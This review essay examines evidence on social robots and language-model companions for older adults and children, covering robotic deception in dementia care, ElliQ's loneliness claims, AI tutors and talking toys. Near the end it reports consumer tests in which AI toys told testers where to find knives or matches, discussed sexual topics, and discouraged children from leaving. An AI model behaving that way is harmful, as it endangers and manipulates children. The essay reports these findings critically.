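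In *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* (Wangmo, Tian and colleagues, 2025), worries about deception arose mostly when the interviewers raised the idea of giving Pepper a relative's voice. One older person said, "If it's the son, then it's the son, then I can react to that." A family caregiver did not want his father to feel that Pepper was him, and thought "Pepper should be Pepper". Both accepted that a robot might talk but objected to a false impression of who was talking.

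Participants paid much less attention to what Pepper might conceal. In those 67 interviews, people worried about constant surveillance by wearable devices and home sensors but not by Pepper, which has cameras and microphones. Wangmo and colleagues call this a blind spot, although a few caregivers in the French-speaking interviews did mention data protection. Danaher considers hidden recording the worst kind of robot deception. If he is right, the blind spot is worrying, because people can't object to recording that hasn't occurred to them.

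Nearly all the participants feared that robots would replace human care. *Use of a Humanoid Robot in Supporting Dementia Care* (Liao, Jao and colleagues, 2023) found a similar emphasis among 194 people, mostly Americans, who commented on a video of Pepper. The researchers sorted the comments into eight categories, which included cost, privacy and the replacement of humans but not deception. This shows that the philosophers' main objection is not the public's, though deception could still be harmful.

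Sparrow and Sparrow proposed settling the question with a *deliberative poll*, in which a representative group of older people would question experts on both sides before voting. They predicted that the group would reject most care robots. The Swiss interviews cannot replace such a poll, because the participants were not a representative sample and did not hear from opposing experts, but they partly support the prediction. People preferred human care but would often accept a robot for fetching water or picking things up, and some thought robotic care would be better than none. Sparrow and Sparrow did not want the poll to compare robotic care with no care, because they thought society could choose to pay for more human carers, though some participants evidently doubted that it would.

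### Telling children what a robot lacks

If affection for a robot depends on a false belief, correcting the belief should weaken the affection. Caroline van Straten, Jochen Peter and colleagues tested this in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020). Children aged 8 and 9 met a NAO robot, and the researchers made clear to some of them that it lacked human capacities such as emotions and self-awareness.

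These children saw the robot as less humanlike than the other children did, so they had understood the message. They also trusted the robot less, but the researchers detected no difference in how close the two groups felt to it.

The result for closeness counts against Sparrow's second step. Children seem able to like a robot without thinking it has feelings, at least on a first meeting. The pupils in the Swedish map-reading study similarly chatted to a robot they knew could not understand them. But a brief experiment can't show whether honesty would weaken a friendship over several months, which is the timescale that matters for a companion.

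The drop in trust suggests that some of the children's trust had rested on a misunderstanding. Whether the drop is harmful depends on what the children were trusting the robot to do. A tutor may want a pupil to accept the robot's spelling corrections, but a parent may be relieved if a child becomes less willing to tell it secrets. Since telling children what the robot lacks did not detectably reduce how close they felt to it, manufacturers have a weak case for withholding that information.

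### A resident who takes Paro for an animal

Explanations work less well for people who can't remember them. Staff at Sakura had to tell residents every day what Pepper was. A resident with advanced dementia who takes Paro for a living seal may be told that it is a robot, then forget by the afternoon and worry that it is hungry.

Sparrow's second step is most plausible in a case like this, because the resident's comfort may well depend on her mistake. His fourth step is weakest here, since she can hardly have a duty to correct a belief she can no longer correct. But the people around her can still do wrong, and they have to decide what to say.

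Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, describes an old woman who turned to Paro because her son no longer wanted to see her. The woman was trying to comfort herself by comforting the robot. She felt understood, but, Turkle writes, "Paro understood nothing." Danaher would ask for more evidence before calling the relationship false, but Paro's few responses to touch and sound would not provide much. Turkle is most troubled that the woman had lost her son's company and received a machine, a worry that is easy to share without holding any theory of mind.

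Caregivers disagree about giving a robot a relative's voice. One professional in the Swiss interviews thought that using a Pepper this way would be "fooling" someone with advanced dementia. Another had been at work when her own mother's carers rang, with her mother raging in the background. She could not leave and nobody else in the family was free, and she said she would have been glad to send a Pepper that spoke in her voice.

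Staff at Sakura rationed Ito's time with Paro based on how the robot affected her. Her beliefs about it seem to have mattered less to them.

Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* asks whether good intentions towards patients with dementia would justify building robots that can deceive them, and leaves the question open. Some of the disagreement is factual, and staff can find out whether a resident is calmer with Paro, whether a correction upsets her, and whether relatives visit less once she has it. But people who agree on these facts could still disagree about whether her comfort is worth having. The best guide to that question of values is probably what she would have wanted. Sparrow and Sparrow's own argument supports this, since it appeals to what people want from life. Families could ask someone with early dementia whether she would mind being left to believe that a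 robot was a real animal.

Without such guidance, it seems reasonable to let a resident enjoy Paro without repeatedly correcting her, and to answer honestly if she asks what it is. That does not extend to inventing a story about where the seal was born, which would add new falsehoods to the one she already believes. A robot with her son's voice is harder to defend. She might think he is already there and stop asking when he is coming, and staff would then have one less reason to ring him.

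## Language-model robots and voice assistants with older adults

Since about 2023, researchers have been replacing the prepared sentences of older robots with a language model. The review *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) found that most systems put the model on an existing robot, such as Pepper or NAO. The model handles the conversation, while older software still controls the movements. Such a robot might talk with a resident at length but be unable to help with a simple physical task, such as picking up dropped glasses.

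Qiu and colleagues found good evidence that older people enjoy these conversations, take part in them and want to continue. They found little evidence of changes in people's health, independence or the care they receive. Many studies consisted of a single session, and many had no comparison with a scripted robot or a human helper.

The studies often didn't include the robots' intended users. Researchers tested a well-being coach on healthy office workers, and tested some dementia-care systems only on invented patient profiles or on groups that excluded people with dementia.

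Two of the longer studies in the review lasted four and five weeks. In the five-week study, a robot led memory and language exercises in a retirement home. Over time, participants described pictures in more detail and repeated themselves less when listing words from a category. But people often do better on a test when they take it again, so practice could explain much of the improvement.

### A hospital robot before and after its language model

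The clearest record of a robot being given a language model comes from a day hospital for older people in Paris. In *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot*, Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues (2025) tested ARI, a wheeled humanoid robot about as tall as an adult. It greeted people, gave directions and explained what would happen at their appointments. The 97 participants were 65 patients and 32 relatives or friends. Each used the robot once, in a session of about 45 minutes that included the questionnaires.

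The first version of ARI combined rules, stored answers and an older text generator. The team then rebuilt the dialogue software around Vicuna, a language model with 13 billion parameters, and later refined it. After each session, participants rated the robot's acceptability from 6 to 30 and its usability from 0 to 100.

| | Before the model, May–July 2023 | Model added, September–December 2023 | Refined, March–May 2024 | Usual threshold for a marketable product |
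|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 43 | 40 | – |
| Acceptability | 15.4 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 25.81 |
| Usability | 47.9 | 57.4 | 69.3 | 72 |

Blavette and colleagues credited the improvement mainly to technical upgrades, above all the language model. The timing supports this better for acceptability than for usability. Acceptability rose significantly when the model was added and changed little afterwards. Usability rose by 9.5 points when the model was added, which was not statistically significant. After the later refinements, it rose by another 11.9 points, a statistically significant increase.

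Along with the model, the team also gave ARI a better display of the conversation, faster face recognition and software that matched voices to people. In the last round, it recognised speech more reliably, moved its head to follow people and showed on its screen when a conversation had started or ended. People will probably find a robot easier to use when they can tell whether it is listening, whatever software generates its replies.

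Each round also involved different people, and the first had only 14. Their usability ratings varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for their average is roughly 34 to 62, which includes the second round's average of 57.4. A few people who disliked robots could have made the old version look worse than it was.

A second article, *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues, 2025), analyses video of 28 patients from the first two rounds. It counts an exchange as successful if the robot gave a relevant and coherent reply. Success rose from 9 of 36 exchanges to 70 of 94, though the robot still failed in about a quarter of them. The share of exchanges in which the robot failed to understand fell from 47% to 17%.

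The researchers were more cautious about the cause here, because the two groups contained different people, who may also have asked different kinds of questions. The percentages count exchanges rather than people, so talkative patients have more influence on the results. The researchers also excluded 13 of the 41 people they recruited, for reasons that included technical malfunctions and refusal to engage with the robot, so the success rates probably overstate how well both versions worked.

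The researchers rated engagement by how much participants spoke, moved and showed emotion, and found no significant difference between the two versions of the robot, even though one understood people far more often. Exchanges averaged only 52 seconds, and many were requests for directions, which give people little opportunity to show enthusiasm. Participants who talked more tended to find the robot less acceptable, perhaps because they were trying to repair misunderstandings, as users of the older smart speakers had done.

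Even with better answers, not everyone thought the hospital needed a robot. One relative said that ARI did the job, "but a good signpost could do it too".

To measure the language model's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the old or new dialogue software, with both versions tested on the same robot at the same time. Liu, Vu and Liu (2026), in *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities*, came closer to this in a simulated care facility. They gave a wheeled robot nine spoken requests, ten times each, using either a language model or a keyword-matching program.

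The keyword program and the language model both handled direct commands such as "Take me to the restroom" almost perfectly. But when someone said "I'm thirsty", the language model sent the robot to fetch something nine times out of ten, while the keyword program never did. Across all trials, the robot did the right thing 93% of the time with the language model and 49% with the keyword program. The language model helps a robot understand indirect requests, but no care-home resident took part, and the ten people who rated the robot were aged 20 to 30.

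### Which early faults remain

In *Between reality and delusion*, Irfan, Kuoppamäki and colleagues (2025) tested open conversation between older adults in Sweden and a robot using GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The robot often interrupted people. Its replies were sometimes slow, repetitive or incoherent, and contained language errors and outdated information. The researchers submitted the article in May 2023, so the model they tested was far weaker than those on sale in late 2026.

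Interruptions and slow replies both arise because the software has to decide whether a pause means the speaker has finished. If it answers too soon, it cuts the person off, and if it waits too long, the conversation drags. Older people often speak more slowly and pause more, which makes both mistakes more likely, and a model that writes better sentences does not by itself prevent them.

ARI did not listen while it was speaking, so people could not interrupt it, and one relative complained about this in 2024. Satake and colleagues then tried a newer robot with 17 older people in London and 8 outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka (*Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, 2026). According to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, participants liked the idea of companionship but still worried about delays,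 turn-taking and shallow conversation. Newer models that take in and produce sound directly should reduce the delays. Liu and colleagues used one for this reason but did not test it with older people.

Incoherent replies have become less common, and complaints are now more often about replies that make sense but miss the point. For *LLM-enhanced Interactions in Human-Robot Collaborative Drawing with Older Adults* (2025), Bossema, Ben Allouch and colleagues ran an eight-week drawing course for 18 people aged 65 and over. In the last three sessions, a robot arm with a camera used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to respond to their drawings, and in the last two it also spoke. Participants liked being able to talk to it, but said its feedback sometimes missed the context or ignored what they were trying to achieve. They preferred to treat its ideas as suggestions they could accept or reject.

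Developers can reduce outdated information by giving the model current documents, such as a calendar. None of these later studies measured how often a robot still gave outdated information, and none tested Swedish, so they cannot show whether the language errors persist.

### Robin's twice-daily check-ins

Robin is one of the few language-model assistants that researchers have put into older people's daily lives. Zubatiy and colleagues are installing it in the apartments of people who live independently in an American assisted-living community. Each participant gets an Echo Dot, a small Amazon smart speaker, and can use its ordinary functions. When a participant talks to Robin, the speaker sends the conversation to a language model on the researchers' servers, which meet American privacy rules for health data.

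Robin uses the community's activity schedule and a profile of each participant's hobbies and preferences. It starts a check-in twice a day, at times the participant has chosen, and might mention the weather, an exercise class that afternoon and any reminders the participant has asked for. The researchers had told participants with the earlier Google Home speakers not to reveal important personal details, because Google would receive them. The speakers would not have kept these details for later conversations anyway.

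The deployment is at an early stage, and Zubatiy and colleagues give neither the number of participants nor any results for loneliness or health. They have seen conversations of more than five minutes with dozens of turns, whereas people usually gave earlier smart speakers a single command. Robin's greater ability has also raised expectations. Earlier speakers could not discuss a book at all, but a former English teacher who discussed one with Robin was disappointed and said it was like talking to "a student who used SparkNotes", a website of study guides.

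The researchers first built a dashboard that sorted and counted interactions, as they had for the older speakers. They ran into problems almost immediately. When they set up Robin for one participant, the person asked, "Do I have to do anything or will it *just work*?" If an assistant works without the person having to do anything, there are few interactions to log. A long chat about a book is also hard to count because it completes no task, though it may be what the participant values most.

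Zubatiy and colleagues now count the turns in each conversation and speak to participants every week. They also ask whether it matters who started a conversation, and whether overall satisfaction would be a better measure than any count. They are right to doubt counts, but satisfaction is also an imperfect measure, because a person may be delighted with an assistant until it gives the wrong time for a hospital appointment. The weekly contact with researchers may also affect the results, since a regular friendly visit or call could ease loneliness or encourage people to keep using Robin.

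### ElliQ and the 95% figure

ElliQ has reached far more people than any of these research systems. It is a tabletop robot with a screen, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. It suggests activities, gives reminders, makes small talk and places video calls, often without the user speaking first. Fortune (2023) gives its price as $250 plus $30 a month, but New York State provides it free to some older residents.

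The best-known result for ElliQ is a "95% reduction in loneliness", which ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) reports from a year-long pilot with more than 800 people. New York State's Office for the Aging and Intuition Robotics ran the pilot and produced the figure themselves. Other well-being results from the pilot were unpublished at the time.

Accounts of the result word it differently. The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) attributes to the company the claim that 95% of participants reported feeling less lonely. That figure measures how many people reported an improvement, not how much less lonely they felt. If 95 of 100 people lowered their loneliness score from 10 to 9 and the other five stayed at 10, 95% would report an improvement, but average loneliness would fall by only 9.5%.

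The figure also leaves out people who gave up early, because it covers only those who used ElliQ for at least 30 days (Small, 2026, *'She Makes Me Laugh'*). If, hypothetically, 40 of every 100 recipients had stopped before then, 95% of the remaining 60 would be 57 of the original 100. People often join such a programme when they are unusually lonely, so some of them might have felt better even without a robot, and only a comparison group could show how many.

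*Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze, 2024) cites a smaller study in which a lower share, 80% of 173 people who used ElliQ for 30 days, agreed that they felt less lonely with it. Some users were surprised or annoyed when it spoke first. In other studies, people found this intrusive, rude or patronising, or thought the robot talked too much. A robot that starts conversations can irritate people who want quiet, but it can also reach people who would never start one.

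Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers' Quality* (2024) reports that users interacted with ElliQ more than 30 times a day. The pairs with Google Home speakers averaged about five interactions a day, but those speakers normally waited for a command.

These results may be weak evidence about language models. The New York pilot ended in 2023, and Irfan and colleagues note that the company updates its private software every three or four weeks. The ElliQ on sale today may therefore talk quite differently from the version that produced the 95% figure.

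Governments have continued to support it. Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026), citing AP News, reports that New York had handed out about 750 of its roughly 900 units by March 2026, though some may be unused. By July 2026, the company had also secured what it called a "landmark statewide reimbursement" in Washington State (Intuition Robotics, 2026).

A more independent study is starting in Texas with state funding, but it has no results yet. Researchers at UTMB were still recruiting people aged 65 and over in late October 2026. Participants will keep ElliQ at home for about eight weeks, and the researchers will look at what they find useful and what does not fit into their day. Melissa Morrow, who leads the study, said, "If ElliQ doesn't fit into someone's life, that is a finding too."

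### Companion dolls and simulated relatives

Hyodol is a South Korean companion robot shaped like a doll. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study that used data from the doll to sort its users into three patterns of engagement. Loneliness and depression fell in some groups, but the changes were not statistically significant.

The same review describes a more encouraging two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom received an AI care robot while the other half served as controls. Loneliness, depression and social isolation changed significantly more favourably in the robot group. In interviews, users mentioned companionship and getting back into a daily routine. This is better evidence than a survey of satisfied users, but the study tested the robot as a whole, so it cannot show whether a scripted robot or a regular phone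 call would have done as well.

A physical body may also matter less when the conversation is good. Qiu and colleagues describe a study in which Lima and colleagues compared a smart speaker, a face on a tablet and a physical robot in dementia care. Participants spoke readily to all three, and verbal engagement was above 94% with each. The robot was harder to use because people had to remember its name to start talking to it, and for someone with dementia that difficulty can outweigh the appeal of a body.

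Blick's *En France, l'IA se met au service des malades d'Alzheimer* (2026) describes a retirement home in south-west France that is testing Livana, a conversational AI, with residents who have Alzheimer's disease. Families personalise Livana for each resident. According to the article, Livana calms residents and stimulates their memory. Euronews' *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer's* (2026) reports that French hospitals are trying similar tools.

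A Taiwanese television report by 游 (2026), *法國療養院用AI模擬家人聲音 減緩失智長者焦慮及退化*, describes a French care home that uses AI to simulate phone calls with relatives and also has robots that hold conversations. The home says that these tools reduce anxiety or slow mental decline. Staff can see whether a resident is calmer after a call, but showing that the tools slow decline would take many months and a comparison group, because dementia progresses at different speeds in different people.

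The Swiss interviewers asked people a hypothetical question about a Pepper with a relative's voice. The question is now practical in this home, where staff could check whether residents believe they are talking to their families and whether the real relatives phone less often.

### After the first two months

Earlier robots often seemed successful for several weeks before people lost interest. Evidence from the third month onwards is therefore especially valuable, but the language-model studies contain almost none.

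| Machine and users | People | Time with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| ARI, Paris day hospital | 97 | One session each |
| Robot arm with a language model, drawing course | 18 | Three sessions |
| ElliQ, early study | 173 | 30 days |
| AI care robot, people living alone | 60, half with the robot | Two months |
| ElliQ, Texas | Still recruiting | About eight weeks |
| ElliQ, New York | More than 800 in the pilot | At least 30 days for the loneliness figure |
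| Robin, assisted living | Not reported | Still running |

New York's programme has run long enough to show whether open conversation prevents the decline in use seen with scripted robots or only delays it. Telling which requires knowing what share of everyone who received an ElliQ, including those who returned it, was still using it after three months, six months and a year. The state and the company could report this share, but the published figures on loneliness and daily interactions do not include it.

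The evidence on attachment consists mainly of warm remarks. Small writes that thousands of older people are "building real relationships" with ElliQ and quotes a user who loves it. These remarks show fondness during use, but not how people would react if the robot stopped working or a state stopped paying for it. If participants in the Texas study have to return their robots after eight weeks, researchers could investigate this inexpensively by phoning them two weeks later to ask whether they miss ElliQ and whether they feel lonelier than before it came.

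### Wrong advice and staff time

Fluent but false answers matter most for questions about medicines or symptoms. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* describes ElliQ as a consumer device that is not meant to detect, diagnose or treat illness. Users may find this limit hard to recognize. WAMC (2023), a public radio station, reported that the robot could do many of a caregiver's tasks, including measuring blood pressure and heart rate.

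To prevent bad advice, developers instruct the model not to give medical advice, limit it to approved sources, or have it give a safe standard reply when it is unsure. The last method can make a robot much less useful. Qiu and colleagues cite a study by Browne and colleagues of a humanoid robot for older adults, in which 47% of logged inputs led to this standard reply. They praise Browne's team for publishing the figure, because few studies report how often their robots fail or nearly cause harm.

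Liu and colleagues limited their robot to five actions, such as guiding someone to a room or alerting a nurse. When a person said "I feel dizzy", the language model alerted a nurse in nine trials out of ten, and the keyword program never did. The language model was much safer, but a care home could not rely on a system that misses one such warning in ten. In another test, the person said they felt dizzy and then asked for their heart medicine. The researchers counted the trial as a success if the robot raised the alarm and went to fetch the medicine, although a nurse might want to examine the person first.

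None of these studies gives a rate of harmful advice in everyday use, and even a very low rate could matter. Suppose 40 residents each had 30 exchanges a day, the number that ElliQ's manufacturer reports, and one reply in 1,000 was dangerous. Residents would receive more than one dangerous reply a day, and staff would probably hear few of them. A trial with 28 patients and 130 exchanges is far too small to detect such a rate.

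There is equally little evidence on staff workload. The Paris studies and the Robin case study do not report how many minutes of staff time the robots saved or used. Researchers did much of the supporting work themselves. In Paris they introduced ARI and showed people what it could do, and in the drawing course a student operated the robots.

A language model should remove some of the work that Wright and others observed. The care worker in Barcelona who rephrased residents' questions for Temi and typed some of its replies might no longer need to do either. But someone would still have to charge the robot and move it out of the way. Momotaz Begum, a roboticist at the University of New Hampshire, wants to reduce the burden on caregivers and doubts that conversation is enough. A caregiver "actually does way more than social companionship", she told AP in ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing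 couple stay in their home* (2026). Her laboratory's robot reminds a man with dementia to eat, drink and exercise, and asks him to answer yes or no.

Language models may save more time on paperwork. Qiu and colleagues describe a voice assistant that asks older people about their symptoms and summarizes the answers for clinicians. Someone still has to read the summaries and catch errors. An assistant that listens for signs of trouble also creates work, because a nurse has to go to a resident's room every time the resident says "I feel dizzy." Managers would need to know how many of those visits were necessary before they could tell whether the assistant had saved any time.

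## Language-model toys, tutors and robots with children

Children now encounter language models in robots, talking toys and on-screen tutors. The tutors have no body, so they least resemble the older social robots, but by far the best evidence about months of ordinary use comes from them. The evidence about robots comes from much shorter deployments, and much of the evidence about toys comes from adults testing them.

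### Eight days with a storytelling robot

*ELLA* (2026) describes a robot that uses generative AI to tell interactive stories to children aged 4 to 6. Parents chose the story themes and four words for their child to learn. Ten children had the robot at home for eight days. The robot worked without an operator, according to *Introducing M* (2026), which describes the hardware. One motor failed, but the robot kept working.

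The robots recorded 14 hours of interaction, or about ten minutes per child per day. ELLA's developers present the results as initial evidence that it helps children learn words. The eight-day study was too short to show whether children would keep listening. Most of the Dutch children with Cozmo played with it for two weeks before use fell rapidly, so a study of that length would have ended while Cozmo was still popular. The third week would be a better test of ELLA, which could still produce new stories by then.

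There is even less evidence from classrooms. For *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), researchers asked young children to bring familiar toys to school and design AI versions of them. Their software, ToyTalk, let the children control each toy's character and behaviour, and the researchers studied what children did when a toy didn't behave as they expected. The study was about how children design toys, though being able to rewrite a dull character might also keep a child interested for longer. It is hard to find evidence that a language-model robot has held a class's attention for even two months, the time Robovie spent in its Japanese classroom.

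### A tutor that teachers built lessons around

Two randomised trials of AI tutors lasted much longer. In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI report on 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly assigned half the mathematics classes to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that is meant to ask pupils questions instead of giving them answers. The other classes had their usual lessons.

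Teachers in the Gemini classes used it in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. They prepared the opening prompts themselves, and each lesson had four steps:

1. The teacher introduced the aims of the lesson.
2. Pupils worked through the material with Gemini, two to a device.
3. The teacher led a class discussion of what they had learned.
4. The teacher summed up the main points.

Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in these classes than in the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice as large. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. Google helped run the trial, but an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and administered the tests. Not every pupil took both tests, and the AEA RCT Registry,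 where the researchers had registered their plans, lists 1,423 with complete results.

The researchers had asked for 12 hours of use, and 69% of pupils reached that total. This surprised the researchers because take-up of new educational tools is often around 5% when people can choose, but pupils in this trial did not really choose. The researchers calculated hours from attendance records, so the figure mainly shows that teachers kept scheduling the lessons and pupils kept coming. Still, teachers averaged about 15 hours, more than requested, and said that pupils rushed to class and wanted more time with Gemini. Google switched to a newer model for the last three weeks, which may have renewed some of the novelty.

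The trial tested Gemini as part of a whole way of teaching. Pupils in the Gemini classes also worked in pairs, used tablets or computers and discussed their answers, and any of these could have helped them. The LearnLM team also writes that the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's.

### A tutor that pupils could ignore

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two school years. The pupils were behind in mathematics and attended remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes in groups of about four to eight. Randomly chosen year groups practised on the website Khan Academy, whose AI tutor, Khanmigo, gave hints and asked questions but would not supply answers. The other year groups had their usual remedial sessions, which in most schools included other practice software.

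The researchers matched Khanmigo messages to exercise records for 563 pupils in the second year. Ninety-six per cent had sent the tutor at least one message, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

| Pupils' messages to Khanmigo | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answers to its questions, with no explanation | 39.4% |
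| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| Mathematical questions or steps of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low-effort replies such as "idk", or requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task messages, such as requests for jokes | 9.3% |

Some of the short answers may have come from cooperative pupils, since Khanmigo's questions invite short answers. Still, pupils put any mathematical thinking into words in only about one message in seven.

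This does not look like a novelty effect wearing off, because most pupils seem never to have formed the habit of asking for help. Among pupils still in the remedial programme, weekly practice rose from 42 to 48 minutes between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, while the number of chats stayed at about 2.6 a week. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself, but the share of sessions in which pupils wrote anything did not detectably change. That is discouraging for robot designers who hope to keep children involved by having the machine speak first.

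Scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, roughly what earlier research would predict from the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without an AI tutor. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers 0.14, the estimated effect of taking part for the whole of the second year. The lower figures include pupils who had left the remedial sessions, often because they had improved. None of these figures isolates the effect of Khanmigo, the AI tutor, because no group used Khan Academy without it.

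Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for any keen pupil, but that "most students don't use it that way." Khan had earlier called the tutor a "non-event" for most students.

### What the teacher contributes

The difference between the Sierra Leone and Tennessee sessions lies in what the adults had planned. In Sierra Leone, talking to Gemini was the lesson, while a pupil in Tennessee could finish every exercise without writing to Khanmigo. A teacher's presence doesn't explain the difference, because the Tennessee sessions also had a teacher or specialist in the room, with a far smaller group to look after.

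| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Ordinary mathematics classes | Remedial groups |
| Length | About two months | Two school years |
| Place of the tutor | Half of all mathematics lessons | Optional help during practice |
| Measure of use | Hours of lessons attended | Messages sent |
| Gain in standard deviations | 0.26 | 0.06 to 0.08 per school year |

The two trials measured use differently, which exaggerates the contrast between them. Pupils in Tennessee attended 94% of their sessions, so their use would also have looked excellent if measured by lessons attended. The trials look more alike when measured by conversations. In Sierra Leone, the 871 pupils in the Gemini classes had 7,421 conversations with it. If they always worked in pairs, each pair had about two conversations a week, with around 15 messages in each, including Gemini's. Tennessee pupils still in the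 remedial programme averaged 2.7 chats a week in the second year and sent roughly four messages in each.

However, in a typical week about half of the Tennessee pupils who practised opened no chat, and a minority of heavy users raised the average. Pupils who would never have started a chat probably benefit most when a teacher makes it part of the lesson.

The trials differ in too many other ways to prove this. The Tennessee pupils were all struggling with mathematics, while in Sierra Leone the strongest pupils benefited most. The Gemini trial lasted two months, so novelty may also have helped. To test the explanation directly, researchers could give every class in a district the same tutor and ask only some of the teachers to plan lessons around it.

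Other evidence also suggests that adults help keep these tools in use, but that keeping children using them doesn't always help them learn. LA School Report describes an AI tutoring programme in which pupils were supposed to complete two half-hour sessions but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. Oreopoulos and Low cite research on older practice software that found larger effects where schools set aside time for it and teachers worked it into their lessons. They also cite a trial of a reading platform in which human tutors encouraged children to use it more, but the children's reading did not improve.

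*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. A language model drafted the tutor's messages, and an expert could revise each one before the pupil saw it. These pupils did at least as well as those tutored by humans alone. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the platform presented the tutor to pupils as human. The result therefore provides little evidence of how pupils treat a tutor they know to be artificial. The older robot studies used the reverse arrangement, in which a hidden person supplied the machine's intelligence.

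All these tutors were on screens. A robot might be better at getting a reluctant pupil to ask for help, since some earlier experiments found that people follow a physical robot's requests more readily. But the Dutch children in the L2TOR trial learned no more with a robot than with a tablet, and a teacher can't easily supervise a robot for every two pupils.

### What testers got toys to say

Talking toys are older than language models. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) gives the example of Hello Barbie, a doll with speech recognition that could hold only a narrow range of conversations. Newer toys use models similar to those behind adult chatbots, and they also tend to produce errors and unsuitable content.

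The consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund has tested language-model toys two years in a row. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) covered four: a plush rocket called Grok, a teddy bear called Kumma, and two small robots, Miko 3 and Robot MINI. Companies market them for children between 3 and 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Some of the toys told testers where a child could find matches or knives.

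Kumma had the weakest safeguards. The National (2025) reported that it explained how to light a match and, in conversations of more than ten minutes, discussed sexual topics in detail. According to the PIRG report, as quoted by FlowingData (2025), one toy introduced sexual ideas the testers had not raised, and two of the four toys sometimes discouraged testers from leaving when they said they had to go.

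A year later, PIRG tested seven toys. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The $120 panda listed ten places in a house to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on. One likely reason is that a long conversation can outweigh the developer's instructions.

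These results show what a toy can say, but not how often children hear it. The testers were adults who kept conversations going on subjects that few small children would raise. NBC News likewise put its own safety questions to each of the five toys it tested. Carley (2026), in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*, cites a January 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, a children's media organisation, in which more than a quarter of toys' responses were unsuitable for children. That percentage depends on what the assessors said to the toys, so it doesn't show how often a child would hear unsuitable responses in ordinary play.

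Some of the tests are closer to ordinary play than others. A four-year-old is unlikely to ask about sex for ten minutes but might well ask where the matches are. Every child eventually has to stop playing, so a toy that objects when someone leaves will do this to many children, whatever they have been talking about.

### What children met in ordinary play

Researchers at the University of Cambridge filmed 14 young children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy that runs on generative AI. They then interviewed each child and a parent. Most of their examples in the university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* are of the toy failing to understand.

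When a three-year-old told Gabbo, "I'm sad," Gabbo misheard, replied that it was "a happy little bot" and suggested they keep having fun. When another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it responded with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". Gabbo also mistook parents' voices for the child's and sometimes ignored interruptions, and several children became visibly frustrated.

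The reply to "I love you" sounds as if it came from a safety filter. Manufacturers have to avoid both a loose filter, which lets through the kind of answer that PIRG's testers obtained, and a clumsy one, which treats a child's affection as a breach of the rules. Tests that count only unsuitable content would rate a toy with the clumsy filter as safe.

Children hugged and kissed Gabbo and told it they loved it. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautioned that this might be vivid imagination. Children also hug ordinary teddy bears, and the study had no silent soft toy for comparison. Goodacre is more worried that the toys often tell children they are friends, because a child might confide in a toy instead of an adult and get no comfort from either. The campaign group Fairplay had similarly warned of "false trust and friendship" in a November 2025 advisory, as OPB reported in *Ahead of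 the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). More than 150 experts and organisations endorsed the advisory, including Sherry Turkle.

The Cambridge examples include no explicit content or directions for finding knives, but this is only mildly reassuring. Even if none of the 14 children had met such content, up to about one child in five might still meet it in similar sessions, at 95% confidence. The children also played with just one toy, in a centre, while researchers filmed. A child alone in a bedroom for an hour with a different toy could have a very different conversation.

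These sessions also cannot show whether attachment to a talking toy grows or fades. To find out, researchers could repeat the Cozmo study with a language-model toy and record the conversations. Parents would have to agree to the recording, and many parents in the Cambridge study already worried about what the toy stored and where.

### How makers responded

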